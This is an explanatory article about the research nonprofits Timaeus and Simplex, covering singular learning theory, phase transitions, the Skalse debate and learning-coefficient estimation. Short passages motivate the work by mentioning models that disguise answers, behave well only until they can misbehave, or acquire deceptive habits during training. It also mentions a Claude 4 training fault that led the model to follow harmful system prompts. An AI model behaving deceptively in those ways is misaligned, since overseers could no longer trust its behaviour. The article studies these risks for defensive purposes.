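# Timaeus and Simplex: nonprofits founded to test one theory of neural networks

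## What Timaeus and Simplex are, and the problem they set out to solve

Timaeus and Simplex are small nonprofit research organizations that study what happens inside neural networks, the kind of program that runs chatbots such as ChatGPT. Each was founded to test whether a single mathematical theory, older than today's chatbots, could explain how such networks work. The founders of both expect a good explanation to help make advanced AI safe.

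Timaeus dates its founding to October 2023, when it announced itself publicly. The core team was Jesse Hoogland, the executive director; Stan van Wingerden, who ran operations and had been chief technology officer of a trading firm; and Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, a doctoral student in London. The research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, a mathematician at the University of Melbourne, who later gave up a tenured professorship to work at Timaeus full time. The agenda is based on singular learning theory (SLT), the work of the Japanese mathematician Sumio Watanabe. SLT concerns Bayesian learning, in which a learner updates probabilities as evidence arrives, for models where many different settings give the same behaviour. The name Timaeus comes from a dialogue in which Plato matched the elements of nature to regular solids. Timaeus conceded in its announcement that Plato was wrong about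 this, but its founders admired his attempt to understand nature through mathematics. In June 2026 Timaeus merged into a much larger nonprofit, Resolution.

Simplex says it was founded in 2024. Its founders are Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist who was training rats on simple tasks when ChatGPT made him rethink what intelligent behaviour requires. Their theory, computational mechanics, is a branch of physics that studies what an optimal predictor of a random process must remember about the past. Simplex has stayed independent, and Resolution mentioned it in its launch post as a separate, growing organization.

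In episode 36 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Shai told Filan that Timaeus starts from the learning process, during which a network changes, while Simplex starts from inference, during which a network takes in a text and predicts what follows. He thought both groups were pursuing very similar questions.

### Inside a language model

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers in it, its parameters (or weights). A large language model has billions of them. It reads text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. This task is next-token prediction. The loss measures how badly the model does it: take the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next, compute the negative logarithm, and average over the text. With *w* for all the parameters together and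 *x*₁ to *x*ₙ for the tokens,

L(*w*) = −(1/*n*) Σₜ log p(*x*ₜ | *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁; *w*).

A model's loss at a position is 0.69 if it gave the right token a probability of one half, and 4.6 if the probability was one in a hundred.

Training usually begins from random parameters. At each step, the computer takes a small batch of text, works out which small change to the parameters would reduce the loss fastest, and makes that change. This procedure is called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Researchers save copies of the parameters, called checkpoints, during training and can later compare a half-trained network with the finished one.

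The loss landscape plots the loss as a height over all possible parameter settings, and training moves downhill on it. In real landscapes, the parameters can change in many directions without changing the loss. Some of those changes alter the network's internal workings, so two networks with equal loss may act differently in a situation absent from their training. Drawings of the landscape tend to show a smooth valley instead, and Nathan Labenz reports that Murfet considers them "maximally misleading" in *Embryology of AI*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with Murfet and Hoogland.

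Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position, and every layer adds its output to that vector. This running total is called the residual stream. Inside a layer, attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a second component processes each position separately. Only attention can carry information from earlier text to the current position. Shai stressed this constraint to Filan because it limits how a transformer can keep track of earlier text. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into probabilities for the next token.

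Activations are the numbers a network computes while it processes a particular text. They change with every input, whereas the parameters stay fixed once training ends. Much of the difference between the two organizations is that Timaeus looks mainly at the parameters and the landscape around them, while Simplex looks mainly at the activations.

The standard tool for studying activations is the linear probe. A researcher runs many inputs through the network, records the activation vector *a* for each, and fits a simple formula, *y* ≈ W*a* + *b*, to some known fact *y* about the input. If the formula also works on inputs that the researcher held back, the activations encode that fact in an easily readable form. A well-known series of experiments used transformers trained on moves in the board game Othello. Simplex recounts in its 2024 funding proposal that researchers could not read the board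 linearly when they described each square as black or white, but could when they described it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. The result therefore depends on describing the fact the way the network represents it, and researchers have to guess or derive that description. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. To find out whether the network uses it, a researcher must alter the activations and see how the output changes.

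### Why safety researchers want to read networks

Engineers choose a network's architecture, training data and loss, but training sets the parameters, so nobody writes the procedure that the finished network follows. Interpretability research tries to recover that procedure. Its dominant branch is mechanistic interpretability. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes the aim of this branch as understanding the computational mechanisms behind a network's capabilities. Hoogland and Murfet co-wrote the review with researchers from MIT, Harvard and the company Goodfire.

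The safety argument starts from the weakness of testing. *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) argues that checking a system's inputs and outputs generally does not establish that it does what its makers think it does, a point borrowed from program verification, the field that tries to prove software correct. The paper lists questions that behaviour alone may leave open, such as whether a model has worked out an answer and then disguised it, and whether it knows if it is in training or in use. A model that behaves well because it shares its makers' aims could pass the same tests as one that has merely learned to please them.

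How much testing misses in practice is disputed. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz raised the example of Claude 4. While training it, Anthropic accidentally left out a safety dataset about harmful system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer gives a model), and the model came to follow such prompts when it should have refused. Labenz hopes that monitoring a network during training could catch such a fault before it takes hold, but Anthropic found this one with ordinary behavioural tests and patched it. The argument for interpretability therefore rests mostly on faults that tests would not reveal, such as a model behaving well only until it has a chance to misbehave.

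As a second reason, Riechers told Filan that better understanding might show that a line of development will go badly whatever its builders do, which people deciding whether to continue would want to know. Interpretability may not support such decisions yet. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, finds that current methods have made substantial progress in explaining the insides of models but rarely connect that understanding to action.

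### Finding structure, or deriving it first

Mechanistic interpretability usually works from the bottom up. A researcher finds a part of a trained network that seems to do something recognizable and describes it. The best-known example is the induction circuit, which researchers at Anthropic identified in small transformers. It uses two attention heads in successive layers. The first records which token came before each position, and the second uses that record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once in a text, the model will predict "Potter" the next time "Harry" appears. For larger models, researchers rely on sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. The entries are candidate features, and researchers label them by reading the texts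 that activate them.

The method has produced real discoveries, but researchers have no known correct answers to check its results against. Riechers complained to Filan that people judge sparse autoencoders without any ground truth about which features a network ought to contain. Murfet, who called himself an enthusiast for the technique, told The Cognitive Revolution that it lacks a mathematical foundation connecting it to generalization, the way a network behaves on inputs unlike its training data. No theorem guarantees that a map of a model's circuits still holds after further training. He had raised this with Chris Olah, a leading figure in interpretability at Anthropic, who replied that further training probably reuses the existing circuits for new purposes. Murfet accepted that as a reasonable empirical answer, and one that Anthropic's own comparisons support, but he doubted that checking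 case by case could give the level of assurance that safety may demand.

Simplex works in the reverse order, predicting a structure before looking for it in a network. Its researchers define a process that generates tokens by known rules. They use computational mechanics to calculate what information any optimal predictor of that process must track, and what geometric shape that information should form. They then train a transformer on the tokens alone and use a linear probe to look for the predicted shape in its residual stream, with an untrained network as a control. An intricate shape makes this a stronger test, since a network would be unlikely to contain it by accident.

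Timaeus uses theory more loosely. SLT implies that learning can proceed through phase transitions, which are sudden shifts between qualitatively different configurations. Hoogland and colleagues adopted the working hypothesis that enough of a network's structure forms this way to make the transitions worth cataloguing. A network with a hundred billion parameters might have far fewer transitions, and understanding each one would give a manageable account of the whole network. The theory offers ways to detect when and where in the network something is forming, but it does not specify which circuit will appear, so other tools must establish what has formed. When Timaeus found a new circuit in a small language model in 2024, Hoogland told Filan (2024), in *38.2*, another episode of the podcast, that the team still confirmed it by ablation, which means switching components off and seeing which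 predictions get worse.

Theory-first work has its own weakness, which is that its theorems hold for idealized systems. SLT describes an ideal Bayesian learner, but engineers train networks by SGD. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, reviewed the agenda of Hoogland and colleagues favourably but named the relation between the two as a missing piece. Computational mechanics most naturally describes optimal prediction, and Simplex acknowledged that real AI systems fall short of it. In both cases, experiments can show whether real networks come close enough to the ideal for the mathematics to be informative, but they can't refute the mathematics itself. If an experiment failed to find the structure a theory predicts, the result would be hard to interpret, because the theory might be irrelevant or the network might have too little training or capacity.

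### The case for a separate organization, and the case against

Academics were already working on both theories, but universities had given them little reason to run large experiments on modern networks. Riechers earned his doctorate in the group of Jim Crutchfield, the physicist who led the development of computational mechanics. He told Filan that around 2016 the group considered neural networks unprincipled and preferred its own theory. Shai had come across the theory while working as a neuroscientist about eight years before the interview, but never found a use for it in his laboratory. When the two had a promising result, Riechers wrote to contacts at Google and elsewhere to ask how to pursue it, and people pointed him to MATS, a training programme for newcomers to AI safety research.

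AI companies had the engineers and the models, and Anthropic's experiments supplied the two examples that mainly inspired Timaeus's agenda. But companies under commercial pressure had less reason to spend years checking whether an abstract theory fits. Resolution argued in 2026 that safety research at the companies had collapsed into "too few total bets", most of them purely empirical. Resolution had a stake in this claim, since it was explaining why its founders had not joined a company, but the founding teams of Timaeus and Simplex both believed they were filling the gap it described.

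The work also calls for an unusual mix of theorists and engineers. Timaeus promised a "full stack" approach running from pure mathematics to machine learning experiments. Hoogland told Filan that by late 2024 Murfet and his students in Melbourne were concentrating on the theory, while Timaeus trained many models and tried to apply the tools to larger ones. Simplex, then only its two founders, asked for a year's funding for two research scientists, who would extend the theory to imperfect predictors, and two research engineers, who would build software for defining artificial data, training networks on it and analysing the results. University departments seldom offer mathematicians permanent engineering posts of this kind. Murfet commented under Timaeus's announcement that supervising students had not prepared him for building a scientific institution, and he asked to meet people who had started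 focused research organizations, which are nonprofits that assemble a team around one well-defined scientific problem.

The same arrangement gives an organization a stake in the answer, because salaries, grants and reputations come to depend on the theory's promise. Murfet left a tenured chair for this work, and Riechers turned down a tenure-track post. Simplex shares its name with one of its theory's central objects, the shape formed by all probability distributions over a fixed set of outcomes. In the 2023 proposal on Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, the Timaeus team offered to "assess the viability" of their agenda in six months, and a few lines later expected to have enough evidence by then to "confirm" it. Simplex also told donors that it fully expected its first results to generalize, although it called testing them essential.

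Both teams published ways they could be wrong. Hoogland and colleagues named four: phase transitions might account for too little of a network's structure, they might occur too often for anyone to sort them, each might involve most of the network at once, or the structures they produce might not add up to an understanding of the whole. Simplex allowed that the details of particular architectures might matter so much that its approach would, in the worst case, be useless for interpretability. These are serious admissions, but neither team set thresholds. Hoogland and colleagues did not say how small a share of structure would count as too small, which largely left the idea's proposers to decide whether it had succeeded. After four months, Timaeus reported that it was substantially more confident in its agenda.

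In its announcement, Timaeus also called SLT its focus "for now" and said it expected a broader programme drawing on other mathematics. This flexibility gives it less reason to defend SLT if the theory fails, but also lets it gradually abandon the theory without ever declaring that the test has failed. Outsiders can more easily hold Timaeus to another standard it set in the same four-month report, which was to judge its basic science by what it contributed to alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. By that standard, Timaeus could fall short even if SLT describes real networks well.

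## 2023: singular learning theory and the founding of Timaeus

Singular learning theory starts from the fact that a neural network can compute the same function with many different parameters. Take one artificial neuron with an incoming weight *b* and an outgoing weight *a*, which turns an input *x* into *a* · max(0, *bx*). The settings (*a*, *b*) = (1, 6), (2, 3) and (3, 2) all produce 6*x* when *x* is positive and zero when it is negative. Only the product of the weights matters here, so the parameters can move along the curve *ab* = 6 without changing the output. If *a* is zero, the neuron contributes nothing and *b* may take any value. Large networks have an enormous number of ways to change their parameters without changing their outputs, and some exist only at particular settings, such as those where a neuron contributes nothing.

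Statisticians call a model regular if each parameter setting gives a different probability distribution and every small change to the parameters alters that distribution at a non-zero rate. A model that breaks either condition is singular. Much of classical statistics assumes regular models, but *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls neural networks prime examples of singular ones.

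### Why counting parameters fails

A model with more parameters can usually fit its data better, so statisticians who compare models add a charge for complexity. The usual choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). At half its customary scale, it is

BIC = *n*L + (*d*/2) log *n*,

where *n* is the number of training examples, L the average loss on them, *d* the number of parameters, and log the natural logarithm. The model with the lowest total wins. Each parameter costs half of log *n*, whether or not the model makes any real use of it.

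For neural networks, this penalty is far too high. Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, gives the example of a network with 500,000 parameters that learns from 50,000 images of handwritten digits and still does well on new ones. The BIC would give it a penalty of 250,000 × log 50,000, or about 2.7 million. Guessing among the ten digits at random has a loss of log 10 ≈ 2.3 per image, or about 115,000 in all, and no penalty because it has no parameters. By this criterion, random guessing is better than the network, even if the network classifies every image perfectly.

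### What Watanabe proved

Watanabe replaced the parameter count with the learning coefficient, λ, which depends on the shape of the loss landscape. The parameter settings whose loss is within a small amount *e* of the minimum fill some volume, and λ describes how fast that volume shrinks as *e* does.

With one parameter *w*, the volume is a width. If the loss is *w*², it stays below *e* when *w* lies between −*e*^(1/2) and *e*^(1/2), so the width is 2*e*^(1/2) and the coefficient is the exponent, 1/2. If the loss is *w*⁴, the width is 2*e*^(1/4) and the coefficient is 1/4. When the allowance *e* falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, the first width falls tenfold, from 0.2 to 0.02, while the second falls only about threefold, from 0.63 to 0.2. A larger share of the flatter valley's width remains as the allowance falls, and this is what SLT means by simpler.

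In a regular model, the loss near its minimum is quadratic in every direction. Each of the *d* directions contributes a width proportional to *e*^(1/2), and multiplying the widths adds their exponents, giving *d*/2. The BIC uses this sum as its penalty. A direction in which the loss does not change adds nothing to the exponent. Where flat directions cross, the exponents can't simply be added. For the two-parameter loss *w*₁²*w*₂⁴, Lau and colleagues give a coefficient of 1/4, compared with 1 for the quadratic loss *w*₁² + *w*₂².

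Watanabe proved that a similar law holds for a very wide class of singular models. As *e* goes to zero, the volume approaches

V(*e*) ≈ *c* · *e*^λ · (−log *e*)^(*m*−1),

where *c* is a constant, λ is always a rational number, and *m*, the multiplicity, is a whole number that makes a small correction. The proof draws on a famous theorem of algebraic geometry, Hironaka's resolution of singularities, which shows that a change of coordinates can untangle any such crossing into products of powers like the one above. Lau and colleagues also put the coefficient in terms of information: λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small. By that measure, halving the error costs half a bit in the *w*² valley and a quarter of a bit in the *w*⁴ valley.

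The same number governs Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts from a prior, which spreads belief over all the parameter settings, and multiplies the weight of each setting *w* by exp(−*n*L(*w*)), the probability it assigned to the data. The free energy, a name from physics, is the negative logarithm of the total weight that remains. Settings whose loss exceeds the minimum by much more than 1/*n* lose almost all their weight, so the surviving weight is roughly proportional to the volume V(1/*n*), which shrinks like *n*^(−λ). Taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy formula:

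F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*.

The term *n*L is the loss of the best setting summed over all *n* examples, so it measures how badly the model fits. The term λ log *n* penalizes complexity, which is greater when good settings occupy a smaller share of the whole space. For a regular model, λ equals *d*/2 and the formula reduces to the BIC. The full version also subtracts (*m* − 1) log log *n* and includes a remainder that stays bounded as *n* grows. Under somewhat stricter assumptions, Watanabe also proved that the expected error of a Bayesian learner on new data approaches λ/*n*, so a lower λ means better prediction.

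These theorems describe what happens as *n* goes to infinity. They assume that the examples come independently from one fixed source and that the loss is analytic, meaning smooth enough for a power series to describe it around every point. They also apply to a learner that weighs every possible setting of the parameters, which no computer can do for a large network.

### How one solution replaces another

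The formula applies to separate regions of a single network's parameter space as well as to whole models. Each region has its own lowest loss and local learning coefficient (LLC), and the posterior (the learner's belief after seeing the data) concentrates on the region with the lowest free energy. Suppose solution B's loss is 0.01 lower than solution A's, but its coefficient is 10 higher. Relative to A, B's better fit lowers its free energy by 0.01*n*, and its greater complexity raises it by 10 log *n*. These effects cancel at about *n* = 9,100.

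| Examples, *n* | B's gain from fit | B's extra charge | Posterior odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 69.1 | more than 10²⁵ to 1 for A |
| 8,000 | 80 | 89.9 | about 19,000 to 1 for A |
| 9,118 | 91.2 | 91.2 | even |
| 10,000 | 100 | 92.1 | about 2,700 to 1 for B |

The learner switches almost completely away from A between 8,000 and 10,000 examples, though only the amount of data has changed. This is a Bayesian phase transition. The table shows only approximately where the switch happens, because the formula leaves out the bounded terms. If those terms favoured A by 10, the switch would come about 1,100 examples later.

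Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, tested this prediction on a network small enough for exact calculation. The network, designed by Anthropic researchers, is trained to compress six input values into two numbers and then reconstruct the original six. Its weights can be drawn as six arrows in a plane, and its good solutions form regular polygons. In one, five arrows make a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth input. In another, all six make a hexagon, which lowers the loss but fixes three more parameters, two for the extra arrow and one for its bias. Chen and colleagues calculated coefficients of 7 for the pentagon and 8.5 for the hexagon. The BIC would use 9 for both, half the network's 18 parameters. The hexagon's coefficient is lower than 9 only because rotating all the arrows together doesn't change the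 network's output.

The free energy formula predicted that the switch from pentagon to hexagon would occur near *n* = 600. Chen and colleagues sampled from the actual posterior, using ten datasets at each size, and saw the switch between 600 and 700. Below about 400 examples they could no longer classify the samples reliably, and they warned against reading much into any agreement with the formula in that range. The theorem behind the formula is about infinite data, but it predicted the switch well at a few hundred examples in a network with 18 parameters.

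### The bet of developmental interpretability

Hoogland and colleagues wanted to use these ideas to study how networks develop during training. They named their agenda after developmental biology, which explains an adult organism by how it formed. Their bet has three parts, each dependent on the one before: that the important structures in a network form in discrete stages, that these stages are phase transitions in SLT's sense and therefore change quantities such as the learning coefficient, and that finding the transitions will help developers detect dangerous structures as they form.

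Earlier experiments had shown sudden changes in training, including the formation of induction circuits. Hoogland and colleagues conjectured that most of what machine learning researchers loosely called phase transitions were transitions in SLT's strict sense. They planned to collect examples, check them with existing tools, and then build finer tools. At the least, they hoped to tell other interpretability researchers when a change had happened and which weights it involved. At best, developers could prevent a model from acquiring deceptive habits, or stop its training when such a change began.

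John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, thought they had undersold the idea. He commented that within a phase, a network changes slowly enough for people to see where it is heading. A phase transition breaks that extrapolation, so it is the moment that most needs watching for safety. His argument holds even if most of a network's structure grows gradually, as long as the dangerous parts do not.

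The detection would also have to come early enough. Another commenter, Mikhail Samin, suspected that a network might begin building an algorithm long before the algorithm affected performance. Murfet replied that performance does lag behind the transition, and that the learning coefficient had given an earlier signal in the toy network. He did not know whether this signal came early enough to catch a structure as it began to form, but he guessed researchers could learn what they needed from the transition itself.

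### From Bayesian posteriors to gradient descent

The argument is weakest where it connects SLT's phase transitions to the ones that occur in training. A Bayesian transition happens as the number of examples grows, whereas in ordinary training the dataset stays fixed and SGD moves one set of parameters in small steps. A posterior covers the whole parameter space, so its weight can shift between two distant regions without passing through the parameters between them. SGD has to pass through them, and high loss there may block it. Hoogland and colleagues conceded that physics has no meaningful notion of a phase transition for a single particle, which one training run resembles.

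Chen and colleagues still expected a connection, because the geometry of the loss landscape shapes both processes, and they looked for it by training the same toy network with SGD. The loss stayed level for long stretches and then dropped, and the plateaus matched polygon solutions they had already classified. Their estimates of the LLC rose as the loss fell, which is the direction SLT predicts for the posterior. But the switch from pentagon to hexagon, their clearest Bayesian transition, never appeared in the SGD runs.

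Chen and colleagues concluded that the two kinds of transition need not be related. They proposed a weaker claim, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which says that whenever SGD jumps from one region to another, a Bayesian transition exists between the same two regions. The hypothesis allows for Bayesian transitions with no counterpart in training, such as the switch to the hexagon. For it to hold, the coefficient generally has to rise across each jump. The estimated coefficient rose across every jump they observed, but this is fairly modest evidence, since low-loss solutions tend to be more complex anyway. At small *n*, the terms that the short formula leaves out can also matter. Further analysis suggested that all but two of the jumps had a corresponding Bayesian transition, and it was inconclusive for those two.

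Nobody had shown that larger networks behave this way. When a reader of Timaeus's announcement asked whether phase transitions were established outside toy models, Murfet answered that Bayesian ones were not, although he thought "we can be reasonably confident they exist". The reader had suggested a more ordinary explanation for the sudden drops in loss. If a circuit needs several components and each is useless without the others, learning will be slow at first and then fast, without a phase transition in the physicist's sense. A sudden drop in the loss is therefore not enough to determine whether SLT applies.

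### The founding

The people who founded Timaeus came together around this agenda. According to their proposal on Manifund, Murfet first sketched how SLT might help with alignment in a plan that grew out of seminars at metauni, an online learning community he had founded. Hoogland and Gietelink Oldenziel then brought the theory to alignment researchers through a series of posts on the forum LessWrong. In June and July 2023 the group held a summit in Berkeley, which about 40 people attended in person and 140 online. Watanabe gave the keynote. The agenda came out of the summit, and Hoogland and colleagues published it on 12 July.

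Timaeus dates the planning of the organization itself to June. Hoogland and van Wingerden both had master's degrees in theoretical physics from Amsterdam. Hoogland had co-founded a health-technology start-up before turning to AI safety and had trained at MATS under Evan Hubinger, who became one of Timaeus's two advisers. Gietelink Oldenziel, who had a background in mathematics, took charge of strategy and outreach. Murfet's role was less fixed at first. One version of the October announcement lists him as research director in a core team of four, while another names a core team of three and credits him with establishing the agenda. He kept his post in Melbourne until early 2025, according to MATS's *Daniel Murfet (Dan)*.

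Timaeus began as a remote organization with a first grant through Manifund. It had just finished a round of hiring, starting with two research assistants, Sai Niranjan and George Wang. Several of its collaborators were Murfet's colleagues and doctoral students in Melbourne, and the first papers it listed were largely their work. It said it aimed to make fundamental breakthroughs in technical alignment and turn them into evaluations based on an understanding of what happens inside a model. It also wanted to bring established scientists into the field, which it thought was short of senior researchers. It planned meetings in Amsterdam, Melbourne and Oxford before the end of 2023, and hoped to pilot a course on mathematical methods in AI safety at Melbourne a year later.

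Timaeus named two main risks in its announcement. The first was that it might be wrong about how common phase transitions are, which it called the strongest criticism it knew. The second was that it might be right and help companies build more powerful AI, either through its findings or by drawing more scientists into the field. Timaeus argued that scientists would take an interest in these problems anyway, and that its outreach could help them contribute responsibly. In its Manifund proposal, the team rated the danger from its own research as quite low for the next year and less certain after that. It declined to describe how its research might cause harm and offered a confidential assessment instead. There are good reasons not to publish details that could help people misuse the research, but outsiders had no way to check the team's judgment.

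### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Skalse published his criticism on 19 November 2023, a month after the announcement. He had worked on generalization and had attended the SLT workshop in June. He disputed the claim, which he found in introductory posts about the theory, that SLT explains why neural networks generalize. Many functions fit a network's training data, and most of them would fail on new inputs, yet training usually finds one that works. As he understood it, the SLT explanation was that Bayesian learning favours regions with a low coefficient, and that these regions contain simple functions, which generalize.

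He accepted the theorem but denied that a low coefficient has to mean a simple function. His counterexample is a polynomial with 15 parameters:

*f*(*x*) = θ₁*x*⁴ + θ₂θ₃*x*³ + θ₄θ₅θ₆*x*² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀*x* + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅.

The functions *f*(*x*) = 1 and *f*(*x*) = *x*⁴ both fit the single data point *x* = 1, *f*(*x*) = 1. Most people would guess the constant function. Skalse argued that *x*⁴ has the lower learning coefficient because it uses only θ₁ and leaves the long products free to vary, so SLT implies a preference for the more complicated function.

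The example does not work as written. With enough data to determine the whole polynomial, each of its five terms contributes 1/2 to the coefficient, whether the term is one parameter or a product of five, so both functions have a coefficient of 5/2. The function *x*⁴ has an advantage only in the multiplicity *m*, which affects the much smaller log log *n* term. Replacing the products with powers would fix this. If the constant term were θ⁵, keeping it near zero would contribute only 1/10. Murfet was unsure which function had the lower coefficient in the original version of the example, but he granted that somebody could construct a model with the property Skalse wanted.

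Murfet answered that the coefficient measures how hard it is to refine a nearly correct setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure simplicity in the everyday sense. A contrived model can make a simple function hard to refine. He then split the puzzle of generalization into two questions. The first is how a model with far more parameters than data can generalize at all. Murfet thought SLT came close to answering this, apart from gaps such as the one between Bayesian learning and SGD. The second is why neural networks in particular generalize on real data. He agreed that SLT had no deep explanation for this and only replaced the question with another, which is why networks trained on natural data have low coefficients. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism and that he could not have put it better.

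Several people objected to other parts of the post. Skalse had written that SLT ignores the map from parameters to functions. Patrick Forré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, pointed out that the coefficient depends on that map, which is why an odd parameterization could produce an odd result. He thought Skalse had really shown that deep learning researchers want to know something other than what SLT currently provides. Hoogland argued that the polynomial is unrepresentative because it has the same symmetries everywhere, whereas a neural network gains extra ones at particular parameter settings. For example, when two adjacent straight pieces of a network's function line up, the join between them can slide without changing the function. He expected simpler functions to have more of this local freedom. Skalse thought that was probably true of neural networks, but he correctly said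 that it was an additional assumption that SLT's theorems do not supply.

The exchange also changed what SLT's supporters claimed about it. Hoogland had titled one post "Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick", and Liam Carroll, another SLT researcher, had called his "Why Neural Networks obey Occam's Razor". Carroll defended his title by saying that almost nobody had heard of SLT at the time. Murfet defended the content of both posts but accepted that they could mislead readers. He had met people at the Berkeley summit who believed the theory had solved the second question. He wrote that SLT was "not yet a theory of deep learning" and that he saw its value in understanding phase transitions and emergent structure. Skalse thought it might well be useful for that purpose.

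The discussion left two technical doubts unresolved, one about finite data and one about losses that are not analytic. Skalse considered the infinite-data limit uninteresting because classical learning theory already guarantees good generalization there. Murfet thought experiments would have to show whether the limit was useful. He cited the toy network, where the formula had worked with surprisingly few examples, but left the question open for large language models. Dmitry Vaintrob, who had studied phase transitions in networks that learn modular addition, thought that real networks had enough data to show approximate singularities. In *SLT Is a Thermodynamic Theory of Bayesian Learning*, however, he warns that in high-dimensional networks the error of SLT's approximation at finite data may be very large, perhaps exponential in the number of parameters. Skalse also objected that the most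 singular points dominate the posterior only if the loss is analytic, which it is not in networks built from the common max(0, *x*) unit.

The other doubt is whether SGD behaves like Bayesian sampling. Skalse, the critic, worried less about this than the theory's supporters did. He believed the two behave much alike in practice and did not consider the difference a serious problem. Murfet thought the gap was probably wider than that. Vaintrob agreed with Murfet, because networks that could learn the general rule for modular addition sometimes memorize the answers instead, and he saw no way to explain this without distinguishing SGD from Bayesian sampling. Skalse answered that memorizing also has some posterior probability, so it should happen occasionally. He asked whether it happened more often than the theory predicts, but nobody in the thread gave him a figure.

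Kosoy liked the agenda, but Murfet's narrower claim did not satisfy her. In her later review, she wrote that understanding generalization should have the central place that Hoogland and colleagues had given to phase transitions, because developers need to know that a model's good behaviour will carry over to new circumstances. She also asked what distinguishes neural networks from other singular models, a question close to the one Murfet and Skalse had agreed was open. Timaeus could study phase transitions without answering that question, but it needed to be able to measure the learning coefficient in networks too large for anyone to calculate it by hand.

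## 2023 to 2024: can the theory's main quantity be measured in real networks?

Four months after its announcement, Timaeus published a progress report that began with its main doubts. It had been unsure whether researchers could estimate SLT's quantities in large enough networks, and whether the theory's predictions held for realistic models, especially language models. It also hadn't known how common phase transitions were or whether researchers could detect them. Timaeus now thought its experiments had greatly reduced these doubts. It noted that two of the listed papers were mostly or entirely finished before Timaeus launched.

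All of these experiments used estimates of the LLC, because nobody can directly measure the volume of nearly optimal parameters in a space with millions of dimensions.

### How the estimator works

Lau and colleagues started from the free energy formula, F ≈ *n*L + λ log *n*. If F is known, subtracting *n*L at the trained parameters *w*\* and dividing by log *n* gives λ. The free energy is also too hard to compute, but Watanabe had found a way around this in 2013. He multiplied the loss in the posterior by β = 1/log *n*, which flattens it, and showed that the average of *n*L under this flattened posterior matches the leading terms of the free energy. The factor β is the inverse temperature, a name from physics. Substituting this average for F gives the estimator:

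λ̂(*w*\*) = *n*β × [average of L(*w*) − L(*w*\*)],

where the average is over parameters *w* sampled near *w*\*. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,400, so if the sampled parameters have a loss 0.01 higher on average, the estimate is 724.

One-parameter examples show why a rise in loss can be used in place of a volume. If the loss is *w*², the flattened posterior is a bell curve over which *w*² averages 1/(2*n*β). Multiplying by *n*β gives 1/2, the correct coefficient. If the loss is *w*⁴, the same calculation gives 1/4.

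The samples also have to stay near *w*\*, because a large network has many other solutions. Lau and colleagues therefore added a restoring term, which acts like a spring, and sampled from the density

p(*w*) ∝ exp(−*n*βL(*w*) − (γ/2)‖*w* − *w*\*‖²),

where γ is the strength of the spring. They drew the samples with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary gradient descent with added noise. The sampler starts at *w*\* and repeatedly makes the move

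Δ*w* = (ε/2) × [−*n*β∇L(*w*) + γ(*w*\* − *w*)] + noise.

The first term in the brackets moves the parameters towards lower loss, using the gradient ∇L from a small batch of data. The second pulls them back towards *w*\*. The noise, which has variance ε for each parameter, stops them from settling. The program records the batch's loss at every step, discards the early values, and averages the rest. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of training.

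The user has to choose the settings, and bad choices can produce plausible but wrong numbers. The table lists the failures that Lau and colleagues describe.

| Setting | If too small | If too large |
|---|---|---|
| Step size, ε | The sampler does not spread out fully, and the estimate is too low | Numerical errors make the estimate too high or crash the run |
| Number of steps | The loss is still rising when sampling ends, and the estimate is too low | Wasted computing time |
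| Spring strength, γ | The sampler escapes to a region of lower loss, and the estimate can be negative | The spring overwhelms the loss, and the samples no longer reflect the landscape |

They consider the step size the most important of these. To check it, they use a formula from an older sampling method that rejects moves distorted by numerical error, and recommend a step size at which that method would accept 90 to 95 percent of moves. The spring has no comparable test. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), which uses the LLC as its main tool, describes the aim as letting the sampler cover the volume around one minimum without reaching the next.

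The inverse temperature can also cause trouble. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, found that with Watanabe's value, a larger dataset requires smaller steps, until the gradient outweighs the noise. They replaced the number of examples in *n*β with the batch size. Their language model's batch size of 100 reduced *n*β to about 22. The sampler then explores a wider region, although the LLC is defined in the limit as the allowed error goes to zero.

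These choices also make the estimate depend on the steepness of the loss, which does not affect the true coefficient. For example, the coefficient is 1/2 for both *w*² and 10*w*². With the language model's values of *n*β = 22 and γ = 100, the estimator would give about 0.15 for *w*² and 0.41 for 10*w*², because a strong spring reduces the contribution of gentler directions more. Comparisons between networks can still be informative if the settings stay the same, but individual estimates are not reliable values of λ.

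### Checking the estimates against known answers

The evidence in the original 2023 paper by Lau and colleagues did not make clear whether the estimator recovered the true coefficient, particularly in large networks, as Furman and Lau conceded in *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024). They tested the estimator on deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. A single matrix could compute the same function as the whole network, but many combinations of matrices have the same product, so the network's landscape is highly singular. The mathematician Miki Aoyagi had derived an exact formula for the learning coefficient of these networks.

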